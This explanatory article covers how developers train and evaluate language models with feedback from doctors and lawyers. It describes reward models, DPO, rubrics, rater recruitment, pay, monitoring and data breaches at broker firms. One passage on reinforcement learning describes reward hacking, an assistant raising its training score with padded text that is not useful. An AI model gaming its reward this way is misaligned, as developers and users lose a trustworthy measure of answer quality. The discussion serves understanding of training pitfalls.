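# Training AI models with feedback from doctors, lawyers and other experts

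## What expert feedback is and why specialised fields use it

Expert feedback consists of the judgements, corrections and sample answers that people qualified in a field give to AI developers, who use them to train or test language models. A doctor may compare two replies to a patient's question, and a lawyer may mark a draft contract against a checklist. The practice matters because many people already ask chatbots such questions. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

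Suppose a man writes that his left calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight three days ago, and asks which stretches will help. One answer says he has probably strained a muscle, describes four gentle stretches, recommends a cold pack, and suggests seeing a doctor if the leg is no better in a week. A second, shorter answer tells him to skip the stretches, have the leg examined today, and call an ambulance if he becomes breathless or his chest hurts.

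Many laypeople would prefer the first answer, which is friendly and detailed and gives the man what he asked for. A doctor would choose the second, because swelling in one leg after a long flight can be a sign of deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that may break loose and travel to the lungs. A strained muscle might still be the more likely cause, but the doctor chooses based on what could happen to the man if that guess is wrong.

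### How a pretrained model becomes an assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word or word fragment across a very large collection of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given the man's message, it might produce a complaint from another traveller, since that is what often comes next on a web forum. Developers then train the model further to turn it into an assistant.

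Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning. People write sample answers, and training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make each word of a sample more probable given the question and the words before it. The model learns tone and layout as well as content. Because the method provides only answers to copy, the model gets no information about how much worse another answer would have been.

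Judging answers is generally quicker than writing them, so developers also collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how good people would find the answer. If answer A gets the score a and answer B the score b, the standard method turns the two scores into a probability:

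P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a three-point lead to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula does not include who made the choices. If most raters preferred the stretches, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly, whereas it would have learned the opposite from doctors.

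In reinforcement learning, the assistant answers a large set of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, so they maximise roughly reward − β × drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without a constraint like this, the assistant can learn to produce strange or padded text that scores well but isn't useful. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

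Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers but needs no separate reward model. It scores each answer as β × log(p/q), where p is the probability the assistant now gives that answer and q is the probability it gave before this training began. Developers put these scores into the formula above in place of a and b. Training then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. DPO is simpler to run because the developer doesn't have to generate and score new answers during training.

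### What an expert can supply

Experts contribute to this process in four forms.

- A demonstration is an answer that an expert writes or corrects for the model to imitate. The doctor could draft the reply about a possible clot, or repair the reply about stretches by adding the missing warning. Demonstrations are the raw material of supervised fine-tuning.
- A comparison is an expert's choice of the better of two answers to the same question. Reward models and DPO both learn from comparisons. The choice alone leaves the reason unrecorded, so a doctor who picked the second answer for its warning and one who picked it for its brevity produce the same label.
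- A rating is a score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, for a single answer. Ratings can show that both answers are bad, which a plain choice between them cannot.
- A rubric is a list of checkable criteria, usually with points, against which someone scores an answer. For the swollen calf, a doctor might award 5 points for mentioning a possible clot, 5 for advising an examination the same day and 4 for listing the signs that call for an ambulance, and might deduct 6 for recommending massage. An answer that meets the first two criteria and no others earns 10 of the 14 available points, or 71%.

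Once a doctor has written a rubric, a less specialised rater or a model judge (a language model that scores answers in place of a person) can apply it. A developer can therefore use a little expert time to score many answers, which is much of a rubric's appeal where that time is expensive.

### Why general raters fall short

A rater without medical or legal training can judge whether an answer is polite, well organised and responsive to the request, but will find it much harder to check whether the content is correct. The rater can look up the usual dose of a drug and still not know that poor kidney function would make that dose dangerous. In a legal memo, the rater may not be able to tell a made-up precedent from a real one, or notice when a real one doesn't support the memo's point.

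Professions also have norms about what a good answer must contain, and an outsider may not notice when an answer breaks them. Legal advice, for example, must account for jurisdiction. A tenant whose landlord hasn't repaired the heating may have the right to withhold rent in one place, subject to strict conditions, but risk eviction for doing so in another. A confident answer for the whole country reads better than one that first asks where the tenant lives, but a tenant who follows it may lose their home. Lawyers are also trained to notice when a deadline is approaching and a client needs representation immediately. Doctors have a similar duty to refer patients whose problems they cannot resolve remotely.

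*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the general goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are too coarse for clinical use, because the right behaviour depends on how urgent the problem is, how much remains uncertain and how much the user already knows. For example, an assistant that sent everyone with a sore leg to hospital would never miss a clot, but it wouldn't help users tell whether they needed to go. OpenAI therefore measures both missed emergencies and needless escalation. Ashley Alexander, its vice-president of health products, told reporters that its latest GPT-5 models advised emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoided needless escalation 99% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported her figures and a lawsuit by a Florida man, who alleges that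 ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how much medical and general preferences differ. They gathered 7,034 comparisons of answers to medical questions from public datasets, where the existing labels mostly reflected the judgement of general users. Three physicians then judged every pair independently. Their choices matched the original labels only 60 to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choice.

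Doctors also disagree with each other. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, which means that any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. Replacing a physician with an ordinary user therefore lowered agreement by about 6 to 10 percentage points, a real gap but a smaller one than the match rate alone suggests. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with medical knowledge. Much of the data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on two models' answers to their own questions, and those visitors know better than a physician reading later what they wanted from an answer.

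The match rate also counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a bulleted list or a missed blood clot, and it does not measure which choice would have served the patient better. The disagreement is still a serious problem for developers, because a given physician disagreed with the original dataset's label on more than a third of these medical comparisons, and a reward model trained on the original labels would have learned from them anyway. Law has less published evidence of this kind, so the case for using legal experts rests more on the nature of the work than on measured disagreement.

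### Training and evaluation

Developers can use expert judgements to train a model, which changes its weights, or to evaluate it, which produces a score and leaves the weights unchanged. They use the score to find weaknesses, choose between versions or persuade customers.

The same expert rubric can be used to train a model or to evaluate it. HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health conversations, includes rubrics that physicians wrote for evaluation. Lyu and colleagues used 3,000 of its questions for supervised fine-tuning and held back 2,000 for testing. The score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, with no sustained gain on the held-back questions. If they had tested only on the training questions, they would have reported a ten-point improvement in medical advice. A score on an expert rubric therefore means little unless we know whether the model was trained on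 that rubric or a closely related one.

### The size and uses of OpenAI's physician network

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that the company's physician network had more than 260 doctors from 60 countries and 26 specialties, covering 49 languages. They had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses, roughly 2,700 each. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported more than 600,000 in January, after two years of work, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* already reported the 700,000 figure in April. In July OpenAI wrote of "hundreds of physicians" and gave no new total for their reviews.

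The physicians assess whether a response is accurate, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful. They point out where it misses context, is worded too confidently or should more directly advise the person to see a doctor. According to OpenAI, this work has affected how urgently ChatGPT encourages people to see a clinician and how it simplifies medical language.

OpenAI is fairly open about using this feedback in evaluation. Its researchers turn physicians' comments into rubrics and other criteria. It has also asked physicians to write their own answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 responses in all, and rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians' own. More recent tests go beyond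 conversation. In November, Pennic (2026) reported in *HLTH26* on physicians' evaluations of GPT-6 Astra as it worked through the inbox of an electronic health record system. Reviewers rated its work clinically safe 99% of the time across 325 tasks, and 93% of 646 physician assessments put it in the top two grades of helpfulness.

The company discloses much less about training. OpenAI (2026) wrote in January, when it introduced its products for hospitals, that the physicians' feedback had "directly informed model training". In July it mentioned "dedicated training" for health conversations, and its executives told reporters that the physicians help train and evaluate its health features. OpenAI does not say in these statements whether the reviews enter training as demonstrations, comparisons, ratings or rubric scores, what share of the 700,000 it used for training, or how it keeps training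 material separate from test material. The total measures effort, and outsiders cannot treat it as a count of training examples.

Many of the physicians who helped to develop ChatGPT Health also took part in HealthBench, an OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's for *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*. If the same doctors influence both the product and the test, a high score is good evidence that the model meets their idea of a good answer. It is weaker evidence that other doctors would approve, and weaker still that patients end up healthier.

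### What other developers disclose

Patel and Thng (2025), in *How we are building the personal health coach*, report more than 1 million human annotations and over 100,000 hours of human evaluation for Google's AI coach in the Fitbit app. These totals are larger than OpenAI's count of physician reviews, but the two cannot be compared directly because Google's include work by both generalists and specialists in fields such as cardiology, sleep and sports, with no separate figures for each group. Patel and Thng present the work as validation, and they also describe using evaluations to inform the coach's system instructions, the standing text that steers a model without changing its weights. This is a third way expert opinion can reach users.

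In announcing its *Copilot Health* preview, Microsoft cites an external panel of more than 250 physicians from over 24 countries who give clinical guidance and safety feedback. Microsoft promises that users' conversations in Copilot Health are not used to train AI, but does not say whether the panel's feedback is. Anthropic appears to have published no comparable count of clinicians. According to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*, when Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, Kauderer-Abrams, one of its life sciences leaders, spoke of training methods that reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

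The legal publisher Thomson Reuters (2026) says that for three years its thousands of in-house subject experts sat "outside the training loop" while general models improved. It involved hundreds of experts in developing its own model, Thomson, from the design of the training objectives to the final evaluations. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* that the developers used direct preference optimization (DPO) in a last round of alignment training. The use of DPO alone does not show what part the experts played in that round, because the preferred and rejected answers it needs can come from people or from another model.

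Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, uses lawyers' comparisons to rank its systems and decide how to improve them. *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* (2026) explains that the company converts lawyers' choices into scores using Elo, a chess rating method based on the same kind of formula as a reward model. Those scores imply that lawyers prefer Harvey's assistant to generic models more than 70% of the time.

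Harvey has been more explicit than OpenAI about how it uses expert material in training. For Tenet, a legal model built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, Harvey prepared about 1,750 practice tasks. Each contains a short request in the style of a law firm partner, a file of client documents and an expert rubric averaging 50 pass-or-fail criteria. A model judge scores the finished work against the rubric, and that score is the main part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Harvey worked with Mercor, a firm that recruits professionals for AI training, and others to build the expert datasets and review synthetic ones.

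The practice tasks share the structure of Harvey's own benchmark, so the company tested Tenet on benchmark tasks that it had held back. Tenet met every criterion on almost twice as many of these tasks as the original Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. The training also used synthetic and public legal data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the experts. Holding tasks back guards against memorised answers, but not against omissions shared by the rubrics for the practice and benchmark tasks. If the lawyers who wrote them never thought to ask for a warning about a filing deadline, Tenet could leave it out and still pass.

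## Recruiting, checking and paying qualified raters

A developer has to decide which kind of lawyer it needs before recruiting, because a litigator is more likely than a mergers lawyer to notice that an answer leaves out a filing deadline. A requirement such as "ten years' experience" is rarely specific enough. The job description should cover licence, specialty, seniority, language and the jurisdiction where the person practises.

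The answers about the swollen calf need a rater who regularly sees patients with new, unexplained symptoms, as family doctors and emergency physicians do. The rater should also know how to get a same-day scan in the patient's country. An eminent eye surgeon would be a worse choice, even with the same licence. For the tenant without heating, a local housing lawyer is more useful than a famous constitutional lawyer who doesn't know when local law lets tenants withhold rent.

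### Where developers find experts

Some developers recruit experts directly, as OpenAI did for its physician network, or already employ them, as Thomson Reuters does. These developers can vet each expert, explain what they want and work with the same people for years. But experts who have reviewed thousands of one company's answers may come to share its idea of a good answer, and they have a financial reason to stay on good terms with it. Such a network also takes time to build, which is a problem when a developer needs a new kind of expert quickly, such as Portuguese tax lawyers.

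Hospitals and law firms have already checked their employees' credentials, but those employees have little time to spare. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 lawyers to compare or score legal work written by AI. Eleven came from the pro bono programmes of two large US law firms, and Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data, recruited the other 40. The researchers valued the law-firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and the Snorkel recruits' time at $125, for a total of $48,500 over about 242 hours. Those figures imply that the law-firm lawyers averaged just under two hours each and the Snorkel recruits about five and a half.

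Brokers find professionals and sell their work to AI developers. The largest include Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which runs a platform for freelancers called Outlier. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge. A Chinese version appeared on 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). According to Dzieza, Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge advertises litigators who have appeared before the Supreme Court.

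Brokers can also hire quickly. On a Sunday evening, Mercor offered a job to one worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, and expected her on an introductory video call 45 minutes later. But a developer that hires through a broker knows less about who is doing the work.

Gig work attracts some members of a profession more than others. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A surgeon with a full schedule is less likely to take part. In JudgmentBench, which found its lawyers through law firms as well as a broker, 37.3% of them were senior associates and 11.8% were partners.

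This skew may do little harm when raters check whether an answer cites the right statute, but it matters more when they judge whether to settle a case, which depends heavily on experience. A developer can check for skew by comparing its raters' specialties, seniority and types of employer with those of the profession as a whole. It can also give the same items to raters recruited through different channels and see whether their judgements differ.

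### Checking credentials and testing judgement

Medical regulators and bar associations in many countries publish registers of the people they license. A developer can check that an applicant's name, licence number and specialty match a current entry. An impostor can copy a real doctor's details from the register, so the developer also has to match the applicant to an identity document. Repeating the identity check later can catch raters who have since lent or sold their accounts.

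Outlier uses an identity-checking company called Persona. Its privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents, selfies and facial measurements, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). False credentials usually show up as a mismatch in one of these checks. A rater whose licence looks genuine but who does badly on basic questions in the specialty is also worth checking again.

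Mercor uses AI to interview applicants in structured 20-minute video calls, according to Contrary Research, which writes about start-ups for investors. Katya's AI interviewer asked specific questions about her CV, and her job offer then required a background check. Such interviews are cheap to run and can show whether someone talks knowledgeably about their work, but an articulate applicant may still be a poor judge of a drug interaction, or may be using a chatbot to answer. For doctors and lawyers, the professional register is better evidence of qualification, and a test on sample items is better evidence of judgement.

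In such a test, applicants judge items on which a panel of experts has already agreed. Many weak applicants pass if the test is short. Suppose the pass mark is 80%. Someone who matches the panel only 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing a ten-item test, but an 8% chance of passing a 50-item test. Someone who matches the panel 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing the short test and a 99% chance of passing the long one.

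The longer test is expensive. Lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, and at that pace 50 comparisons would take more than an hour and a half. That is hard to justify for someone who then works only a few hours.

Fair test items are also difficult to choose because qualified people often disagree, as the physicians working for Lyu and colleagues did. A developer that tests applicants only on undisputed items learns little about how they handle difficult ones. It can add some contested items, ask applicants to explain their choices, and have a senior specialist assess the explanations.

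After selecting raters, the developer needs to train them in the task without telling them what to conclude. They should know who the users are, what each score means and when to skip an item. If the developer tells doctors to prefer short answers, their labels will reflect the developer's opinion about length instead of their own.

The developer can then monitor raters' judgement by mixing in items with known answers, and their consistency by repeating some items weeks later. It can also pay for a second opinion, as Lyu and colleagues did for ClinAlign. One physician reviewed each draft rubric and an independent physician audited the changes. The rubric went back for another round unless both agreed.

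### What a budget buys

Lyu and colleagues report paying 111 physicians $24 an hour for 632.2 hours of work, a total of $15,172.80. Each of the 7,034 finished rubric sets took an average of about 5.4 minutes of physician time and cost about $2.16. The average physician worked 5.7 hours and earned $137.

The 5.4 minutes per rubric set may include time spent choosing between answers as well as reviewing rubrics. Three physicians chose between two answers to each question. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric, under instructions to produce 7 to 20 criteria, and at least two physicians reviewed it. Some rubrics needed two or three rounds of review, so the average was 1.34 rounds, or about 2.7 individual reviews. Adding the three choices gives about 5.7 physician judgements per rubric set. If the reported hours include all of them, each judgement took about 57 seconds. If the hours cover only the rubric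 reviews, each review took about two minutes.

Neither figure leaves much time for thought. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes just to read two 300-word answers, and more time to look up a dose or consider what is missing. The physicians may have worked longer than they recorded, but if the published figures are right, many of their judgements must have been quick impressions.

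In the same paper, physicians finalised 75.3% of the rubric sets in the first round. This could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers had too little time to find their faults. A developer could tell which by planting errors in some drafts, such as a dangerous dose, and counting how many the reviewers removed.

If each choice instead took two minutes and each review took five, a rubric set would need about 19.4 minutes of physician time, and the whole project about 2,274 hours.

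The hourly rate makes an even larger difference. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in October that recruiters were offering US civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour. The table shows both time budgets at different rates.

| Hourly rate | Where the rate comes from | 632 hours, as in ClinAlign | 2,274 hours, with slower review |
|---|---|---:|---:|
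| $24 | Physicians' pay in Lyu and colleagues | $15,000 | $55,000 |
| $125 | Value that Yang and colleagues gave Snorkel recruits' time | $79,000 | $284,000 |
| $400 | Highest rate for civil rights attorneys in PYMNTS | $253,000 | $910,000 |
| $1,000 | Value that Yang and colleagues gave law-firm lawyers' time | $632,000 | $2.3 million |

These rates are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues used $125 and $1,000 to estimate the value of the lawyers' time, much of which they did not pay for, while the $400 is the top of an advertised range. The totals also leave out the cost of recruiting and testing people, and any broker's fee. Still, a small budget buys little time at professional rates. At $400 an hour, ClinAlign's $15,172.80 would pay for 38 hours, enough for about 117 rubric sets at the slower pace. A developer with that budget has to choose between a few careful judgements and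 many hurried ones, unless it can find experts who charge less.

### Pay and working conditions

The advertisements that offered lawyers $400 an hour also offered $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Some workers get more, as the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) suggests.

Average earnings are far lower than the top advertised rate of $400 an hour would suggest. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to a New York Times article that also appeared in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 a day each, which someone paid $400 an hour would earn in 20 minutes. Pay also varies widely. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who earned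 about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

The hourly rate is also a poor guide to how long the work will last. Katya's first Mercor project involved writing questions, ideal answers and rubrics. She was saving the money for a flat, but the project stopped two days after she joined, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. A later project was almost identical but paid $8 an hour less. It also required her to find questions that the model would fail, with no extra time for each task.

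Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed described rising requirements, shorter time limits and falling pay. People who couldn't keep up lost their place to new recruits. A screenwriter quoted by Longreads called it "the gig economy to the very extreme".

Workers may also spend time unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an estimate that about 34% of the time people spend working on a platform is unpaid. At that rate, a job advertised at $45 an hour pays about $30 for each hour worked. AlgorithmWatch also describes a worker in India who compared chatbot answers for Outlier for about three days. Outlier suspended the account for an alleged policy breach, and the worker received nothing. The company replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

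Many of these accounts come from writers, film workers and general data workers. Doctors with hospital jobs can more easily turn down a bad project, so their experience may be better. But Mercor also uses lawyers in the same system of temporary projects.

Software monitors many of these raters as they work. Mercor's contractors use Insightful, a program that records working time to the second. Time it classes as unproductive may reduce their pay, and after several minutes without typing it shows a prompt to check whether they have been working. Keyboard activity is a poor measure of expert work, because a doctor who has stopped typing may be thinking about the diagnosis.

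On some Outlier projects, Scale takes an image of the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Scale warns in its August 2026 notice, as described by Popular AI, that automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases after a single image.

The companies say they need monitoring to record hours accurately and stop cheating, which mainly means using AI to do the work. Scale adds that monitoring protects clients' confidential information and that workers turn on the recording tool themselves. Workers who refuse can stay on Outlier but cannot take paid sessions on projects that require the tool.

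Many professionals are uneasy about training a possible replacement. "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," the video editor Katie Williams told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Futurism. Mimi, a television writer in Dzieza's article, had heard an Emmy-winning director compare the work to digging his own grave, but she was a single mother and took it because she needed the money.

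### How poor work gets through

Working conditions affect the data as well as the workers. Chris, another television writer who worked for Mercor, feared losing his place if he seemed slow, so he turned off Insightful while he read instructions. When he ran over the time limit, he stopped the timer and kept working unpaid. The recorded time would have made the task look easier than it was, and a manager relying on it could have set a shorter limit.

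Recorded times can also be too long. Yang and colleagues excluded 56 records of more than 30 minutes from their time calculation. The longest was 54 hours, probably because someone had left a page open.

Developers should therefore look for signs of rushed work in the judgements themselves. Raters who rush may miss planted errors, judge the same item differently the second time, or keep choosing whichever answer comes first. If many raters do this as a deadline approaches, the deadline is probably the cause.

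Pressure also encourages people to paste in AI output. One retail specialist had to write tasks that a model could not complete. As her limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her questions so that the model would fail. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human.

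Software that looks for an AI writing style may miss text like hers. A better clue is the same unusual phrase or factual error in the work of several people who don't know each other. When raters give judgements rather than written answers, a developer can check whether a rater agrees with one chatbot much more often than with other experts. It can also ask the rater to explain a few recent decisions in a live call. If nobody notices the problem, the developer may pay a doctor's rate for a chatbot's work and train its own model to repeat the chatbot's mistakes.

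The rules need to distinguish hidden AI use from AI use that is part of the project. For example, Lyu and colleagues gave physicians drafts by GPT-5.1 to correct. This can save experts time, but a physician who accepts every draft adds little beyond their approval.

Even an honest, careful specialist can give poor labels outside their own field. The largest groups of physicians in ClinAlign came from surgery and internal medicine, while its question categories included pregnancy, mental health and insurance. JudgmentBench allowed lawyers to skip tasks outside their expertise. A developer that pays by the task should also pay a small amount for an honest skip, because otherwise raters have a reason to guess. A rater may be working outside their expertise if they never skip a task, or if they agree with colleagues on most subjects but not on one.

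### Confidential material and conflicts of interest

An expert's past work would make realistic training material, but much of it may belong to employers or contain other people's confidential information. OpenAI and its data supplier Handshake AI asked contractors to upload documents, spreadsheets and other files from past or current jobs, with the original requests, according to a Wired report summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. OpenAI told contractors to remove proprietary and personal information first and gave them a tool to help. Legal experts cited by Storyboard18 said that relying on contractors to recognise what was confidential created a serious intellectual property risk.

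Doctors and lawyers also risk breaching their professional duties of confidentiality if they upload material from real cases. Deleting a patient's name may not hide their identity if the record describes a rare disease in a small town. A business deal may still be recognisable from its date and price. The client or patient never agreed to the upload, and the developer may not be able to remove the information after training a model on it.

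Invented documents avoid much of this risk. In what Mercor calls "world-building", lawyers, bankers, teachers and other professionals act as a team in their own field, with email, calendar and chat accounts. They produce a hundred or more files about an imaginary situation, such as a mining company deciding whether to build data centres. Another team uses the files to write difficult tasks for a model. This takes a lot of labour, and one worker remembered working several 16-hour days in a row.

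Monitoring can expose confidential information even when nobody uploads a file. Scale says in its notice that screenshots may include other tabs, notifications and information about third parties. If a doctor opens a message from the hospital during a monitored session, Scale could receive a patient's details. The company says it deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and that it may keep video for 90 days, with some exceptions. A doctor can reduce the risk by using a separate computer, or at least a separate account with no hospital messages or files open.

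Raters may see private information about a chatbot's users. On one project, Katya scored what appeared to be real conversations, many with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. Conversations about illness or legal trouble would be far more sensitive. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside companies reviewed conversations without users' consent.

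Secrecy about the client can also create conflicts of interest for lawyers. Workers usually know a project only by its code name, and those who discover the client's identity aren't allowed to tell even their colleagues. One Mercor agreement let them say only that they were providing expertise in a given field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Law firms normally check whether new work conflicts with the interests of existing clients, but a lawyer who doesn't know who the project is for can't make that check and could end up helping a company the firm is suing. The broker could prevent this by giving the client's name in confidence to the firm's conflicts team.

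Experts may also have a stake in the result. A radiologist who fears being replaced has reason to mark an AI's report harshly, and one who wants more work from its developer has reason to mark it generously. Hiding which model or person produced each report reduces both temptations. Brokers also have their own interests. Meta owns part of Scale AI, as Eastern Eye notes, and Scale's customers have included Meta's competitors.

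### Breaches and lawsuits

Identity checks and recorded interviews leave brokers with large stores of sensitive data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a security breach in April 2026. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI services. Another group, Lapsus$, later claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor said that it was one of thousands of companies affected, that it had acted promptly to contain the incident, and that outside investigators were examining it. It did not answer Fortune's questions about the claims by Lapsus$.

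Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, the law firm's summary of its complaint, cites public reports that the stolen data included about 211 gigabytes of candidates' records and about three terabytes of video and identity data. The records reportedly included Social Security numbers, and the video included job interviews. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Mercor faced at least seven proposed or filed class actions by late April.

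Besides suing over the breach, plaintiffs allege that Mercor shared data collected by monitoring contractors' computers with clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models. They also allege that it trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. If that is true, a developer could have paid for expert work and received another firm's confidential documents. Developers therefore need to know where a broker's material came from as well as who produced it.

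Scale's dispute concerns data it collects in normal operation. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb announced five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers and objects to the platform's tracking and biometric checks. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports allegations that advertising trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked. Researchers identified up to 19 trackers and said they could reconstruct a work session from the activity records.

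Scale rejected the complaints the next day. It said it discloses its practices, contributors agree to them, and it neither sells their personal data nor uses it to train customers' models. According to its own notice, however, Scale relies on its "legitimate interests" for screen monitoring, rather than on consent as the GDPR defines it. As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

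Some of this risk comes from keeping data longer than necessary. Outlier's policy allows it to keep identity-verification data for up to two years after a contributor's last interaction. A developer choosing a broker could ask it to delete passport scans soon after each check and keep only the result, where the law allows, so that a later breach would expose less.

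## Asking experts to compare answers or score them

Once a developer has found a suitable doctor, it has to decide what to ask about each answer. If it asks for a comparison of the two replies to the man with the swollen calf, the doctor picks the second, and the developer records only that it won. If it asks for ratings from 1 to 5, the doctor might give the first reply a 1 and the second a 4. On the 14-point rubric described earlier, the first reply scores 0. The second earns 5 points for advising an examination the same day and 4 for listing the signs that call for an ambulance. It misses the other 5 because it never mentions a possible clot, which neither the comparison nor the rating would reveal.

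| Format | What the expert does | What the developer learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reads two answers and picks one | Which answer is better | The reason, the size of the difference, and whether either answer is good enough |
| Rating | Reads one answer and gives it a number | Whether the answer is acceptable | The reason, and whether other experts use the scale in the same way |
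| Rubric score | Checks one answer against each criterion | Which requirements the answer meets | Anything the rubric's author didn't think to include |

Ratings are hard to compare when experts use the scale differently. Suppose a strict doctor would give two answers a 2 and a 3, and a lenient doctor would give the same answers a 4 and a 5. Both prefer the second answer, but if the strict doctor sees only the second and the lenient doctor only the first, the worse answer gets the higher rating. Comparisons avoid this problem because each doctor judges both answers by the same standard. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this case against ratings but also criticises comparisons, because a choice alone cannot show how a doctor weighed safety against helpfulness.

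Scores and comparisons can give quite different impressions of the same answers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, asked doctors to judge treatment plans for 100 infertility cases without knowing who or what had written them. The plans came from a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, a second model also trained with reinforcement learning, and the patient's own physician. The first model's average scores for accuracy, reasoning and feasibility were only 0.05 to 0.12 points higher than the second's, with all the averages close to 4. But when the doctors picked the best plan for each case, they chose the first model's 51.2% of the time, the second model's 26.2%, and the physician's the rest of the time.

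The choices showed a preference that barely showed in the scores. But the doctors also found more hallucinations in the favoured model's plans (18.6% against 15.0%), a difference that a developer would have missed by collecting only choices.

### Turning choices into rewards

The formula that reward models use to turn two scores into a probability is called the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. With rA and rB as the rewards for answers A and B, it reads:

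P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Only the difference between the two answers' rewards matters. Adding 10 to both changes nothing, so a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. An answer can therefore have a much higher reward than the other and still be unsafe.

The formula can also be used in reverse, so if experts choose A with probability P, the gap is ln(P / (1 − P)). In 66.9% of comparisons in JudgmentBench, lawyers chose the document that the researchers had intended to be better. The odds are 0.669 / 0.331, or about 2 to 1, which gives a gap of about 0.70. A 90% preference gives a gap of 2.2.

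The gap measures how consistently experts prefer one answer to another, not how much the choice matters. It is 2.2 when nine in ten doctors prefer the tidier of two correct answers, but only 0.4 when they split 60 to 40 and one of the answers could kill someone.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that produces a single number instead of predicting the next word. For each pair, training calculates the probability that the model gave to the expert's actual choice, and tries to reduce this loss:

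loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

Training on each comparison raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the rejected answer's, with a strength of 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gave the expert's choice. The strength is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, but only about 0.05 when the chosen answer already leads by 3 points, because P is then about 0.95.

Suppose 1,000 lawyers compare the same two documents and 669 choose A. If A's score is 0.70 higher than B's, each choice of A adds a push of 0.331 to widen the gap, and each of the 331 choices of B adds a push of 0.669 to narrow it. The pushes in each direction total about 221, so the gap stays at 0.70.

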